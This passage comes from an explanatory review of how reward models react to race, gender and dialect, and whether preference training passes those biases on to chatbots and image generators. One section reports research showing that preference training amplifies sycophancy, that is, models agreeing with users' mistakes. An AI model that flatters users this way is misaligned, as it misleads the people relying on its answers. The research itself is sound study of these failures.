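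A high figure in the last column means that the reward model takes context into account, because someone who asks for the next sentence of a story is better served by a relevant stereotype than by an irrelevant sentence. InternLM2 avoided stereotypes best but preferred the irrelevant sentence more than half the time. Across the 16 dedicated models, those that avoided stereotypes more also tended to prefer coherent text less, with a correlation of 0.63. If developers used such a reward model to pick the best of several answers, it could reject relevant ones.

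That trade-off may depend on the format of the test. The original prompts contained only the opening sentence and no instruction. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added a request to continue the text, InternLM2 chose the irrelevant sentence in only about 13% of pairs instead of 56%. Its overall preference for the anti-stereotypical continuation also fell from 59% to 45%, so it no longer avoided stereotypes. Much of its earlier good result had come from not scoring the sentences as continuations of a text.

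WinoGender is a set of sentences about 60 occupations in which only the pronoun changes, such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and the same sentence with "she" or "they". The reward model Skywork scored the female version above the male one in 27% of 240 pairs, while Eurus did so in 65%. INF-ORM and ArmoRM were close to an even split, at 47% and 51%. Of the 16 dedicated reward models tested, six favoured male pronouns, four favoured female ones, and six showed no clear preference.

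ArmoRM was almost perfectly balanced on pronouns but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet. Ghazaryan and Dönmez describe this as disagreement between two tests of the same bias. The tests also measure somewhat different things, because a reward model that favoured "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses could follow the stereotype in every case and still have no overall preference between the pronouns.

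The pronoun results are also fragile. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed 9% to 32% of individual choices and raised Skywork's figure from 27% to 39%. Even rescoring the same sentences in batches of a different size changed 2% to 20% of choices, because the score differences were so small. Differences this small would have little effect on training unless the KL penalty was very weak.

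Elle also used StereoSet, along with BBQ, to test seven older reward models, and found a different pattern of stereotypes in each. In one BBQ question, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the reward model scores "The Muslim", "The Christian" and an answer meaning "unknown". One reward model, Beaver, never chose "unknown", while another, built on the small language model Pythia 1B, nearly always did. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women or Hispanic people.

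UltraRM, one of the seven, was among the most accurate on BBQ, which also tests for stereotypes, but on StereoSet it preferred stereotypes about every kind of group. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also tested it on StereoSet and found the strongest overall preference for stereotypes among their 27 models, with the anti-stereotypical continuation winning only 32% of pairs. Some of Elle's apparently neutral models were indifferent even between sensible and irrelevant continuations, so their language comprehension may have been too poor for them to favor stereotypes.

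Elle then told the reward models which demographic group to answer for. This made Beaver and one other model more likely to reward stereotypes and a third model less likely to. A developer therefore cannot rely on such an instruction in the prompt to reduce stereotyping.

### Whether better reward models are less biased

Song and colleagues tested eight reward models and concluded that better ones are fairer. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested a similar idea on stereotypes about people. Across the 24 models with published RewardBench results, they correlated the benchmark score with the tendency to avoid each kind of stereotype.

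| Kind of stereotype avoided | Correlation, all 24 models | Correlation, 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Religion | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Gender | −0.37 | 0.18 |

Higher-ranked models avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often. They avoided gender stereotypes less often, but this correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07) and mostly reflects the kind of model. Language models scored by their implicit reward tend to rank lower on the benchmark and show little preference for or against gender stereotypes, whereas dedicated reward models prefer them at every rank.

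When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models built on the same family of language models, the correlation for race disappeared, so even that result does not mean that raising a reward model's accuracy makes it less biased. Some families produce reward models that both rank highly and avoid racial stereotypes. This could be because of the starting models or because developers trained the reward models on similar, newer data. A developer who picks a reward model from the top of the leaderboard may get one that avoids racial stereotypes, but would have to test it for gender stereotypes.

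### African American English

Dialect can be used to test whether a reward model reacts to race when the text never mentions it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) took 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, all in mainstream American English, and used fixed rules to rewrite the prompts and both answers in African American English. Ten of the rules change grammar and ten change spelling to reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

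All 17 reward models tested ranked the rewritten pairs less accurately than the originals. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average and by 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. For the question about the PIN, one model correctly preferred a refusal in mainstream English, but in the rewritten version it preferred an answer that gave the PIN as "1234".

Mire and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is a shortage of African American English in preference data. The rewriting itself could also be responsible. In an earlier validation of the spelling rules, speakers of the dialect rated the rewritten texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, and any unusual spelling might lower accuracy, whether or not it is related to race. Because the researchers rewrote the answers too, the test does not measure how well a reward model ranks mainstream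 answers for a user who writes in African American English, which is probably the more common situation.

The reward models also scored the rewritten texts lower, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the model. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 texts that people had written in African American English, paired with human translations into mainstream English, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English, and two showed no significant preference. These texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they are unlike what a reward model normally scores. Still, the results show that the penalty on machine-rewritten text is not a general penalty on the dialect.

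Another comparison changed only the dialect of the answer. All 17 models preferred an answer in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American English. Training on these rewards would push a chatbot towards mainstream English for everyone. Whether this is unfair depends partly on what speakers of the dialect want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

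*The Dialect Tax* (2026) confirms that reward models do not consistently favour one dialect. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores to matched texts in the two dialects, but the dialect each model favoured varied by task. In reward models from one developer, the average gap was +0.41 when training started from the base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 when it started from the version trained to follow instructions. Words and word fragments found only in the dialect texts, when scored one at a time, received higher scores than those found only in the standard texts, so a simple penalty on dialect words cannot explain the gaps.

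### Words for groups of people

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies, up to 256,000 per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They did not choose in advance which groups to test. In a small reward model built on Gemma, "blacks" was among the lowest-scoring answers, close to "killers" and "Hitler". In one built on Llama by the same developer, the lowest-scoring answers were mostly fragments of computer code, but also included "homosexual" and "homosexuals".

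These scores are less informative than they look, because almost no plural noun for a group of people is a sensible answer to the question. The Gemma-based model gave "pathologist" exactly the same score as "blacks", so that score alone does not show prejudice. Evidence of racial bias would require comparing "blacks" with an equally odd answer such as "whites".

Christian, Kirk and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings with those of people, using a website where about 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas. "Black people" ranked about 203rd of roughly 7,500 items for the visitors but 6,591st on average for the reward models. The visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words. They also answered a slightly different question, since the website asked only which of two items they ranked higher. These differences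 could explain some of the gap of more than 6,000 places, but probably not all of it.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues attribute the low ranks to training for harmlessness. Words for minorities often appear in hateful text, which judges reject, so a reward model may learn to give the words themselves low scores. This fits what the researchers found when they searched for the short answers with the lowest possible scores. "Jews" was among them both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A reward model that had learned hostility to Jews should have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question, so the low score in both cases looks more like avoidance of the topic. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the researchers did not examine or change the training data.

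### Sensitivity and learned shortcuts

There is strong evidence from different research groups and dozens of models that reward models react to protected attributes. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that race and gender also predict the scores of reward models for images. The evidence about which groups are disadvantaged is much weaker. Reward models trained on forum data favoured replies from someone who claimed to be black or a woman, but Demir and colleagues found that identical answers scored higher with prompts associated with white people or men.

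Results for a single reward model can conflict too. OffsetBias 8B was trained on data designed to remove several known biases. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests on StereoSet, it avoided racial stereotypes more than any of the other 26 models, choosing the anti-stereotypical continuation in about 70% of pairs. In the tests of Mire and colleagues, it lost 5 points of accuracy on African American English and favoured mainstream English in both machine-rewritten and human-written texts. An auditor who used only StereoSet would call it unusually fair on race and miss its preference for mainstream English.

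A reward model may also react to an attribute for reasons other than a shortcut learned from its preference data. It may have inherited the reaction from its starting model, as the differences between model families suggest, or it may be responding erratically to unfamiliar text, which plausibly explains some of the dialect results. The convergence that Kumar and colleagues found is the best evidence for such a shortcut. Their repair does not help identify the source, because adding random prefixes penalises reliance on prefixes whether the reward model learned it from the preference pairs or inherited it.

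In a more informative experiment, a developer could train one reward model on the real training pairs, a second on the same data without the pairs that mention the attribute, and a third with each mention moved to the other answer in its pair. The developer would repeat this with at least two starting models and measure the bonus each reward model gives for the attribute on otherwise identical answers.

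If the reward model learned a shortcut, the bonus should appear with the original data, largely vanish after the deletion, and change sign after the swap. For example, if people chose the answer with the mention in 70% of the relevant pairs, and the mention was unrelated to everything else in the answers, the ideal bonus would be $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$ with the original data and −0.85 after the swap. A reaction inherited from the starting model would survive the deletion and differ between starting models. To check whether the reward model is reacting to unfamiliar text, the developer could test an equally unusual but harmless statement, such as "I am left-handed."

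Deleting the pairs properly would be the hardest part, because proxies such as "my husband" would remain after every explicit statement was gone. The developer would need to search for these too, and might still miss some.

Even a clear shortcut could have arisen either because judges preferred answers because they mentioned the attribute, or because the better answers happened to mention it. To find out which, a developer could show judges the same answer with and without the mention, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for lists and jargon. If the judges are indifferent, the correlation is accidental and balancing the data should remove it. If they prefer the same version as the reward model, the model has predicted their preference correctly, and collecting more of their choices would only strengthen the bias.

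## Whether the trained model inherits the reward's reaction

Chatbot users never see the reward model's scores, so its reaction to race or gender affects them only if training on those scores changes what the chatbot writes. In theory, even a small reaction can have a large effect, but experimental results vary. Image generators have followed the reward closely, some language models have hardly changed, and one reward designed to penalise bias has reduced it.

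### How far a small bonus goes

Suppose a reward model gives every cautious answer a bonus of $\delta$ and otherwise scores cautious and bold answers alike. By the formula for the optimal trained model, training multiplies the odds of a cautious answer by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\delta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 4.5, so a model that was cautious half the time becomes cautious 82% of the time. If the reward model instead adds $\delta$ to cautious answers to women and subtracts $\delta$ from cautious answers to men, a model that was cautious half the time with both groups becomes cautious 82% of the time with women and 18% of the time with men.

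A bonus for answers tailored to the user's group doesn't cancel the way a prompt offset does, because tailored and untailored answers to the same prompt compete with each other.

With GRPO, the effect also depends on how much the other scores vary. GRPO usually divides scores by the group's standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.15 counts as 0.075 if that deviation is 2 and as 0.5 if it is 0.3. A demographic bonus therefore matters most on prompts where the answers are otherwise about equally good.

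### When a behaviour becomes more common

Real rewards rarely add the same bonus to every answer of one kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived a more general condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They wanted to explain why models agree with users' mistakes more often after preference training, but their theorem holds for any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't.

Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that show the behaviour. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the answers that show it, and $m_0$ the same average over the answers that don't. The optimal trained model then shows the behaviour with probability $p^*$, where

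$$p^*-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. If the two kinds of answer have the same distribution of scores apart from a fixed bonus $\delta$, then $m_1/m_0 = \exp(\delta/\beta)$ and the simpler formula applies.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. With the same bonus as before, a behaviour found in 1% of answers rises only to 4%. Training on a biased reward should therefore change a behaviour most when the starting model shows it in a moderate share of its answers.

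When the KL penalty is strong, the condition reduces to a comparison of average scores, and the behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average. When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can make the behaviour more common even if its average score is lower. Suppose that answers without a stereotype all score 0. Of the answers with one, 95% score −0.5 and 5%, perhaps those that work it into a charming story, score +1. The stereotyped answers average about −0.43, so an auditor who compares averages would expect training to discourage them. At $\beta = 1$ it does, multiplying their odds by 0.71. At $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies their odds by about 1,100. Most audits of reward models report averages or win rates, so they could get the direction of the change wrong.

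Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in average reward back to the judges. For every pair in which only one answer shows the behaviour, they convert the share of judges who prefer that answer into log-odds, then average the log-odds across pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges correctly, the gap in average reward has the same sign as this average. The average can be negative even when most judges prefer the behaviour in most pairs. If 60% of them prefer it in nine pairs out of ten and only 1% do in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.1, so answers that show the behaviour get a slightly lower reward on average.

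To test the theory, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then sampled several responses from another model and kept the one with the highest score. With more samples, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the questions where agreeing responses had the higher average score and fell on the rest.

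The reward gap thus predicted the direction of change for each question. These experiments cover only sycophancy and approximate training by selecting among finished responses. Applying the result to race or gender is reasonable because the mathematics does not depend on the behaviour, but it is still an extrapolation.

### Training on a reward that favours tailored answers

Demir and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment for race and gender, with real training. Their audit of Skywork, described earlier, had found a constant of about 0.24 in favour of white and male prompts, plus a bonus of 0.09 (race) or 0.15 (gender) for answers matched to the prompt. GRPO removes only the constant. The white prompt got the higher score in 69% of comparisons and the male prompt in 74%. The average absolute difference was 0.51 for race and 0.44 for gender, about twice the signed average, so the reaction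 varied considerably between cases. Some of that variation may be between prompts, and training would cancel that part.

The audit may understate the bonus for matching the prompt, because it used only answers without demographic words. An answer that openly addresses a black or female user might get a larger bonus, and such answers became common during training.

To start with as little demographic bias as they could, the researchers took Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model with no post-training, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that did not refer to people. They then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with Skywork as the reward model, using only pairs of prompts in which race or gender should make no difference. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment on four splits of the data and tested each model on pairs it had not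 seen.

As training went on, the model's Skywork score rose on prompts that mention nobody's race or gender, so it was becoming more helpful by that measure. Its treatment of different groups diverged:

- On DiscrimEval, stating a person's race or gender had a larger effect on the odds of a "yes" decision.
- On questions from the difference awareness benchmark where equal treatment is correct, accuracy fell.
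- Three language models judged open-ended answers on whether the substance, the tone and the assumed ability would stay the same for another group, and whether the answer commented on race or gender unasked. Scores fell on all four criteria.

One prompt asked how to help a grandmother find a plan under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. For a white grandmother, the trained model began with her well-being and financial security. For a black grandmother, it recommended "culturally competent, patient-centered support" and a search for special programmes for black patients. When asked about the schooling of a typical female chef, it wrote that women excel in plant-based cuisine. Most of this reads as an eager attempt to tailor the answer rather than as hostility, though some of it is plainly stereotyped and some of the statistics it gave look invented.

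A further test links these changes to the reward. Demir and colleagues took the model's answers to the male prompt, changed the gendered words, and used Skywork to score them as answers to the female prompt. They compared these scores with those of the answers the model had written for the female prompt, then did the same in reverse and for race. Before GRPO, the two sets of scores were nearly the same. Afterwards, the answers written for the group named in the prompt scored higher. The model had learned to write, for each group, the kind of answer that Skywork scores highly when the prompt names that group.

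This is the most direct evidence of inheritance in a language model, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in an ordinary training run. Every GRPO prompt mentioned race or gender unnecessarily, whereas most prompts in ordinary training mention neither. The odds formula can't be used to estimate the size either, because it describes the exact optimum, and a run of 1,000 steps stops far short of that. At the experiment's KL weight of 0.001, a bonus of 0.15 would multiply the odds of a behaviour by more than $10^{65}$ at the optimum.

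The experiment also had no comparison run with a reward model that lacked the bonus, so some of the stereotypes may have come from Qwen's original training and reappeared as the answers grew more elaborate. Demir and colleagues say only that the reward model's reaction is part of the cause.

### Four attempts to keep the answers together

Their tests of four modified training objectives partly make up for the missing comparison, because the tests change the training signal but keep the starting model, prompts and reward model the same. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts in a pair, $y$ and $y'$ be answers to them, and $\tau$ be a rule that swaps the demographic words in an answer, for example changing "she" to "he".

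*Response Matching* compares the text directly by measuring, at each word, how far the model's next-word probabilities differ between the two prompts. It adds the average difference to the loss. This worked well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on long answers, where the model inserted short demographic phrases into otherwise similar text and the two answers then diverged. Even if each word had only a 0.5% chance of starting a divergence, a 400-word answer would diverge 87% of the time. The method also penalises harmless differences, such as those in pronouns.

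*Reward Symmetrization* gives each answer the average of two scores:

$$\tfrac12\big[r(x,y)+r(x',\tau(y))\big]$$

An answer that scores well only under its own prompt loses credit. However, an answer with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with 5 and 5, because averaging does not penalize the gap. The trained model also learned to add paragraphs about gender or race, perhaps because such commentary scores well under both prompts. It gave a man a neutral comparison of fixed and variable mortgages, but told a woman that women often prefer fixed rates and that these are safer for them.

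*Reward Expectation Matching* compares the average scores of the answers to the two prompts and penalises the squared difference:

$$\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]\Big)^2$$

The weakness is the prompt offset, which means that with Skywork, equally good answers would score about 0.24 higher for the white prompt than for the black prompt. Training would then tend to close this gap by making answers to white users worse or answers to black users better. This would introduce a real difference in quality to correct a score gap that may exist only in the reward's scale.

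*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* removes the offset by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt:

$$\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\Big)^2+\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\Big)^2$$

Under the female prompt, for instance, it compares the scores of answers written for women with those of answers written for men, once the gendered words match. Any constant that Skywork adds to the female prompt raises both averages equally, so the difference between them reflects the advantage of writing differently for each group. This is the part of the reward's reaction that GRPO would otherwise teach.

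| Objective | What training compares | Failures that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Next-word probabilities under the two prompts | Inserted demographic phrases, answers that drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | Nothing directly, since it averages two scores for one answer | Paragraphs of unrequested commentary on race or gender |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Average scores, each under its own prompt | Identity or diversity themes for one group, changes of substance |
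| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Average scores under the same prompt | Mostly disclaimers and comments, with few changes of substance |

All four models had Skywork scores similar to ordinary GRPO's on prompts without demographic content. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching earned the highest ratings for open-ended answers. Its pair of answers to the Medicare question scored 95 out of 100, against 47 for ordinary GRPO. Individual ratings are noisy (chance-corrected agreement between judges was only 0.26 on answers that should be invariant), but averages over many pairs are more reliable.

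None of the objectives restored the starting model's invariance; they only slowed the growth of the differences. One reason is that each adds a limited correction to a reward that still favours tailoring. When Demir and colleagues doubled the weight of the correction in the last method, the DiscrimEval gap shrank, but the Skywork score, the judges' ratings and accuracy on equal-treatment questions all fell.

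Answers can differ even when their average scores are equal, because the reward model may value two different styles equally. The swapping rule also misses names. The starting model was a demanding standard for comparison because it had learned from conversations without people in them and was not very helpful.

The benefit also depended on the training mixture. In the mixed training described earlier, both corrections still improved the ratings of open-ended answers to invariant pairs, but the DiscrimEval gap grew as large as under ordinary GRPO.

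### Gender-diverse people in early DPO models

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, looked at direct preference optimisation, where the reward is implicit in the trained model. It examined Pythia and Llama language models at several stages of training. Each model continued 90,000 openings such as "Alex came out as genderfluid", and a classifier labelled the attitude to the person as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how many percentage points more often the continuation was negative for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people than for people described simply as men or women.

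| Model | Starting model | After fine-tuning on example answers | After DPO alone | After fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, left it about the same in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. Fine-tuning followed by DPO, the more usual sequence, widened the gap in three of the four models. In Llama 13B, nearly all of that increase came from fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, DPO added between 0.2 and 3.4 points to the gap.

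Ovalle and colleagues suggest an explanation that lies in the training data and has little to do with rewards. Some preference data include insults or offensive material to show a model what to refuse. DPO trains on the preferred and rejected answers together, which lets the model learn the contrast. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lacks this contrast, so the model may pick up harmful content from them, which DPO may then strengthen. Ovalle and colleagues did not test this by changing the data.

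The researchers also compared the implicit rewards within 15,600 pairs of stigmatising statements, identical except that one was about a gender-diverse group and the other about men or women. If the group made no difference, each statement would receive the higher reward half the time. Seven of the eight DPO models gave the higher reward to the statement about the gender-diverse group significantly more often, at rates from 58% to 92%. The eighth did so 51% of the time.

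The models with the most biased implicit rewards did not have the largest increases in negative text, as they would have if trained models simply inherited such reactions. In Pythia 6.9B after DPO alone, the implicit reward favoured the statement about the gender-diverse group in 72% of pairs, yet the gap in negative text shrank by 3.4 points. In Llama 7B, the figure was 83% and the gap hardly changed. The two tests use very different texts, and a reaction to blunt statements of prejudice may have little influence on how a model continues a story about Alex.

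The classifier adds another uncertainty. In one example, DPO changed a continuation about a slow but important transition into one about a person "living a lie" who fears losing her job, which the classifier labels negative. A story about a person who faces discrimination is not always prejudiced, although a model that generates such a story every time does portray these lives as miserable. Another limitation is that both model families are several years old.

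### Dialect and covert associations

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, found little effect of preference training on how a model judges people by their dialect. Their test gives a model a social media post in either African American English or mainstream American English, followed by words such as "He is", and compares the probabilities of words for traits such as intelligence or laziness. For posts with matching meanings, the association score of a trait $t$ is

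$$q(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(t\mid \text{post } i \text{ in African American English})}{P(t\mid \text{post } i \text{ in mainstream English})}$$

A positive score means the model links the trait more closely with African American English. The bias is covert because the text never mentions race.

Before preference training, Llama 3 8B linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English and neutral ones with mainstream English. The overall pattern held after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with each of three preference training methods. It also held with two other datasets, longer training and a second starting model, Mistral 7B. When the posts did not match in meaning, almost all the models linked less prestigious jobs with African American English, both before and after training.

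One run used OffsetBias 8B as its reward model, which favoured mainstream English in the tests by Mire and colleagues described earlier. Training on its scores might have been expected to strengthen the model's bias against the dialect, but the pattern of associations stayed much the same. This is only weak evidence against inheritance, because rewarding a model for writing in mainstream English is different from rewarding it for calling speakers of another dialect lazy. The training prompts rarely led the model to describe such speakers, so the reward may never have scored the behaviour that the test measures.

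Barnhart and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, and fuller training might have changed more. Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3, which was trained far more extensively, came closer to treating the dialects alike across favourable and unfavourable traits. But it linked the great majority of traits more closely with mainstream English, so the researchers say it exchanged one bias for another.

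In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that, among publicly available models, those with preference training had the strongest covert biases. That comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from other differences between the models. The finding prompted a project that used controlled runs, in which preference training left the bias mostly unchanged. This suggests that the bias came mainly from pretraining.

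### Who appears in images and videos

Inheritance is easier to measure in image generators than in chatbots. A chatbot can answer most questions without mentioning race or gender, but a realistic picture of a doctor has to show someone, and researchers can count how often each group appears. The attribute is also part of the image, so a reward model can favour it directly.

*Bias at the End of the Score* tested how images change when they are optimized for a reward model's score. The researchers used generators that turn random noise into a picture and searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward. Ideally, this would make the picture sharper or better composed without changing the person.

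With the reward model HPS, a classifier labelled the person White by the end in 89% of the pictures that had originally shown a non-White person. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. Pictures of White people nearly always still showed White people. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men. A fourth reward model, PickScore, raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

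The direction of the change depended on the reward. When the researchers reversed the process, lowering the reward at each step, non-White people mostly remained non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the other pictures came to show Black people. If the starting noise had simply been unusual, any disturbance, including this one, would have returned the generator to its most common type of doctor. The exact percentages are less certain, because the classifier is built on CLIP, as are HPS and PickScore, and some changes in a picture might affect the classifier more than a human viewer.

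This experiment did not change the generator's parameters. The results show how strongly the reward affects a single picture, but a generator trained on the reward might respond less, for example because training has to work for many prompts at once.

Two other studies did train the generators. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* trained two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, with DPO and GRPO, using rewards based on CLIP. Training made the people in the pictures less diverse, as measured by entropy, which is highest when all groups appear equally often. With two groups, entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0.47 bits for a 90-10 split.

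The researchers then changed the reward. CLIP represents an image as a list of numbers, $h$, and they estimated a direction $v$ in that space that corresponds to perceived race or gender. With $v$ scaled to length 1, they replaced $h$ by

$$h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

before computing the reward, so that the score could no longer use that direction. Training on the altered reward restored most of the lost entropy, while image quality and faithfulness to the prompt held up. This is the comparison that the experiment with Skywork lacked. Removing the demographic information from the reward removed most of the change in the generator, so the reward had caused it.

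In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) followed bias from human choices through the reward to a video generator. They wrote prompts for 42 everyday activities, such as "a person is baking cookies", and 294 more that each named one of seven ethnic groups. Three models that can interpret images labelled the main character's apparent gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video.

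In two widely used collections of human preferences between images, people's choices strongly favoured images of White people and were not neutral on gender. The reward models trained on these choices had the same leanings, but stronger. Cai and colleagues then trained one video generator with different reward models, and the videos shifted towards whichever gender the reward favoured. Representation of ethnic groups remained uneven. The character's apparent gender and ethnicity also became steadier from frame to frame, which improves a video technically but makes a skewed portrayal more consistent.

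The researchers also built preference datasets with a chosen balance of groups and trained new reward models on them, and the generator's output moved in the intended direction. Because the same generator moved in different directions under different rewards, its earlier biases cannot explain the whole change. The labels come from models that may themselves be biased, and Cai and colleagues combined three of these models because single ones had proved unstable.

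### When training reduces bias

Preference training can also make a model less biased. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained a reward model solely to detect bias. They took 2,930 sentences from three stereotype benchmarks and arranged them in 9,000 sets of four. Three commercial language models took turns picking the most and least biased sentence in each set. The researchers converted these choices to scores between 0 and 1 and trained the reward model, a small language model, to predict them.

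They then used the scores to train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft language model with no earlier preference training. The prompts included questions that test for bias, the openings of real online comments, and short scenarios that invite a stereotyped guess.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | GRPO, 4 answers per prompt | GRPO, 8 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of text about race, gender and religion (BOLD) | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
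| Toxicity of continuations (RealToxicityPrompts) | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Correct "cannot tell" answers on BBQ | 27.5% | 28.2% | 31.2% | 37.8% |
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 41.4% |

GRPO cut toxicity on BOLD by at least half and slightly raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The gains on BBQ are less impressive than they look, because the version with four answers per prompt still scored below the one-third expected from random guessing among three options, and some of the reward model's training sentences came from BBQ. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO did best on the other tests, but every training method worsened the BBQ results. They suspect the training data contained too few ambiguous scenarios for Llama to learn from.

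This is consistent with the evidence of inheritance, because Phi-2 moved in the direction its reward favoured, as the video generators did, and that reward happened to penalise biased text. But it contradicts the broader idea that preference training in itself makes models more biased. The effect depends on the reward, and there is no particular reason to expect a reward for general helpfulness to penalise a difference between two users' answers that neither user can see.

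The result also depends on the starting model. Demir and colleagues started from a model that hardly reacted to race or gender, so almost any change would have made it worse. Phi-2 did worse than guessing on ambiguous questions, so it had room to improve. Most developers start from models that have learned from ordinary text and conversations about people, so training could make those models better or worse.

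Much of the remaining disagreement may come from the choice of tests. After ordinary GRPO with Skywork, the model was more accurate on BBQ than the starting model when the question contained enough information, and less biased when it didn't. But the same training lowered its ratings on every criterion for open-ended answers. A study that used only BBQ would have reported that preference training reduced bias.

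A single benchmark can give both results. In the experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues described earlier, training on an ordinary reward increased the effect of explicitly stated attributes on DiscrimEval but reduced bias in the version with names. Demir and colleagues reported only the explicit version, and their result agrees with the first finding.

Other tests look for harmful stereotypes in free text. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) has a language model compare a chatbot's responses and decide whether they differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. Demir and colleagues point out that this test applies one standard to every task and does not specify when a difference between groups is warranted. A model could improve on such a test if it stopped making insulting assumptions about women but learned to add a section on gender and leadership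 whenever a woman asked about her job. The rater might not flag the extra section as harmful, even though the user's question had not called for it.

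## Whether correcting the reward is enough

A developer who finds a bias in a reward model can correct the reward before training on it, or train on it unchanged, test the trained model, and deal with any problems in its answers. The choice depends partly on whether a fairer reward must produce a fairer model, which is a mathematical question.

Choi and colleagues make the fullest case for correcting the reward. They argue that cleaning the preference data is expensive and may not work, because balanced data can still produce an unbalanced reward model. Adjusting decisions afterwards doesn't change the reward's underlying probabilities. The developer can also use a corrected reward to train more than one model.

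### Training under a fairness constraint

Their method adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. The penalty applies when the reward predicts one group's choices better than another's. In simplified form, for probability parity, the objective is

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\lambda_i\ge 0}\;\;\mathcal{L}(r)+\sum_{i=2}^{p}\lambda_i\big(|q_1-q_i|-\gamma_i\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the average probability that the reward gives to the judges' actual choices in group $i$, $p$ is the number of groups, $\gamma_i$ is the gap the developer will tolerate, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight of the penalty.

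The algorithm trains the reward model in rounds. The weights on the gaps between groups all start at zero, so in the first round the reward model learns from the preference pairs as usual. Between rounds, the algorithm compares the groups, raises the weight on any gap that exceeds its tolerance, and lowers the weight on any gap within it. After the last round, it averages the reward model's parameters over all the rounds.

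The penalty uses average probabilities because counting correct rankings would usually give training no gradient. A small change to the reward model's parameters usually leaves every ranking the same, whereas the probabilities change smoothly. The gap in average probabilities can understate the gap in correct rankings, although Choi and colleagues say it never does. Suppose the reward model assigns the judge's choice a probability of 0.6 on every pair in group A, and in group B assigns it 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.3 on the other half. Both averages are 0.6, so the penalty is zero, yet the model ranks all of group A's pairs correctly and only half of group B's.

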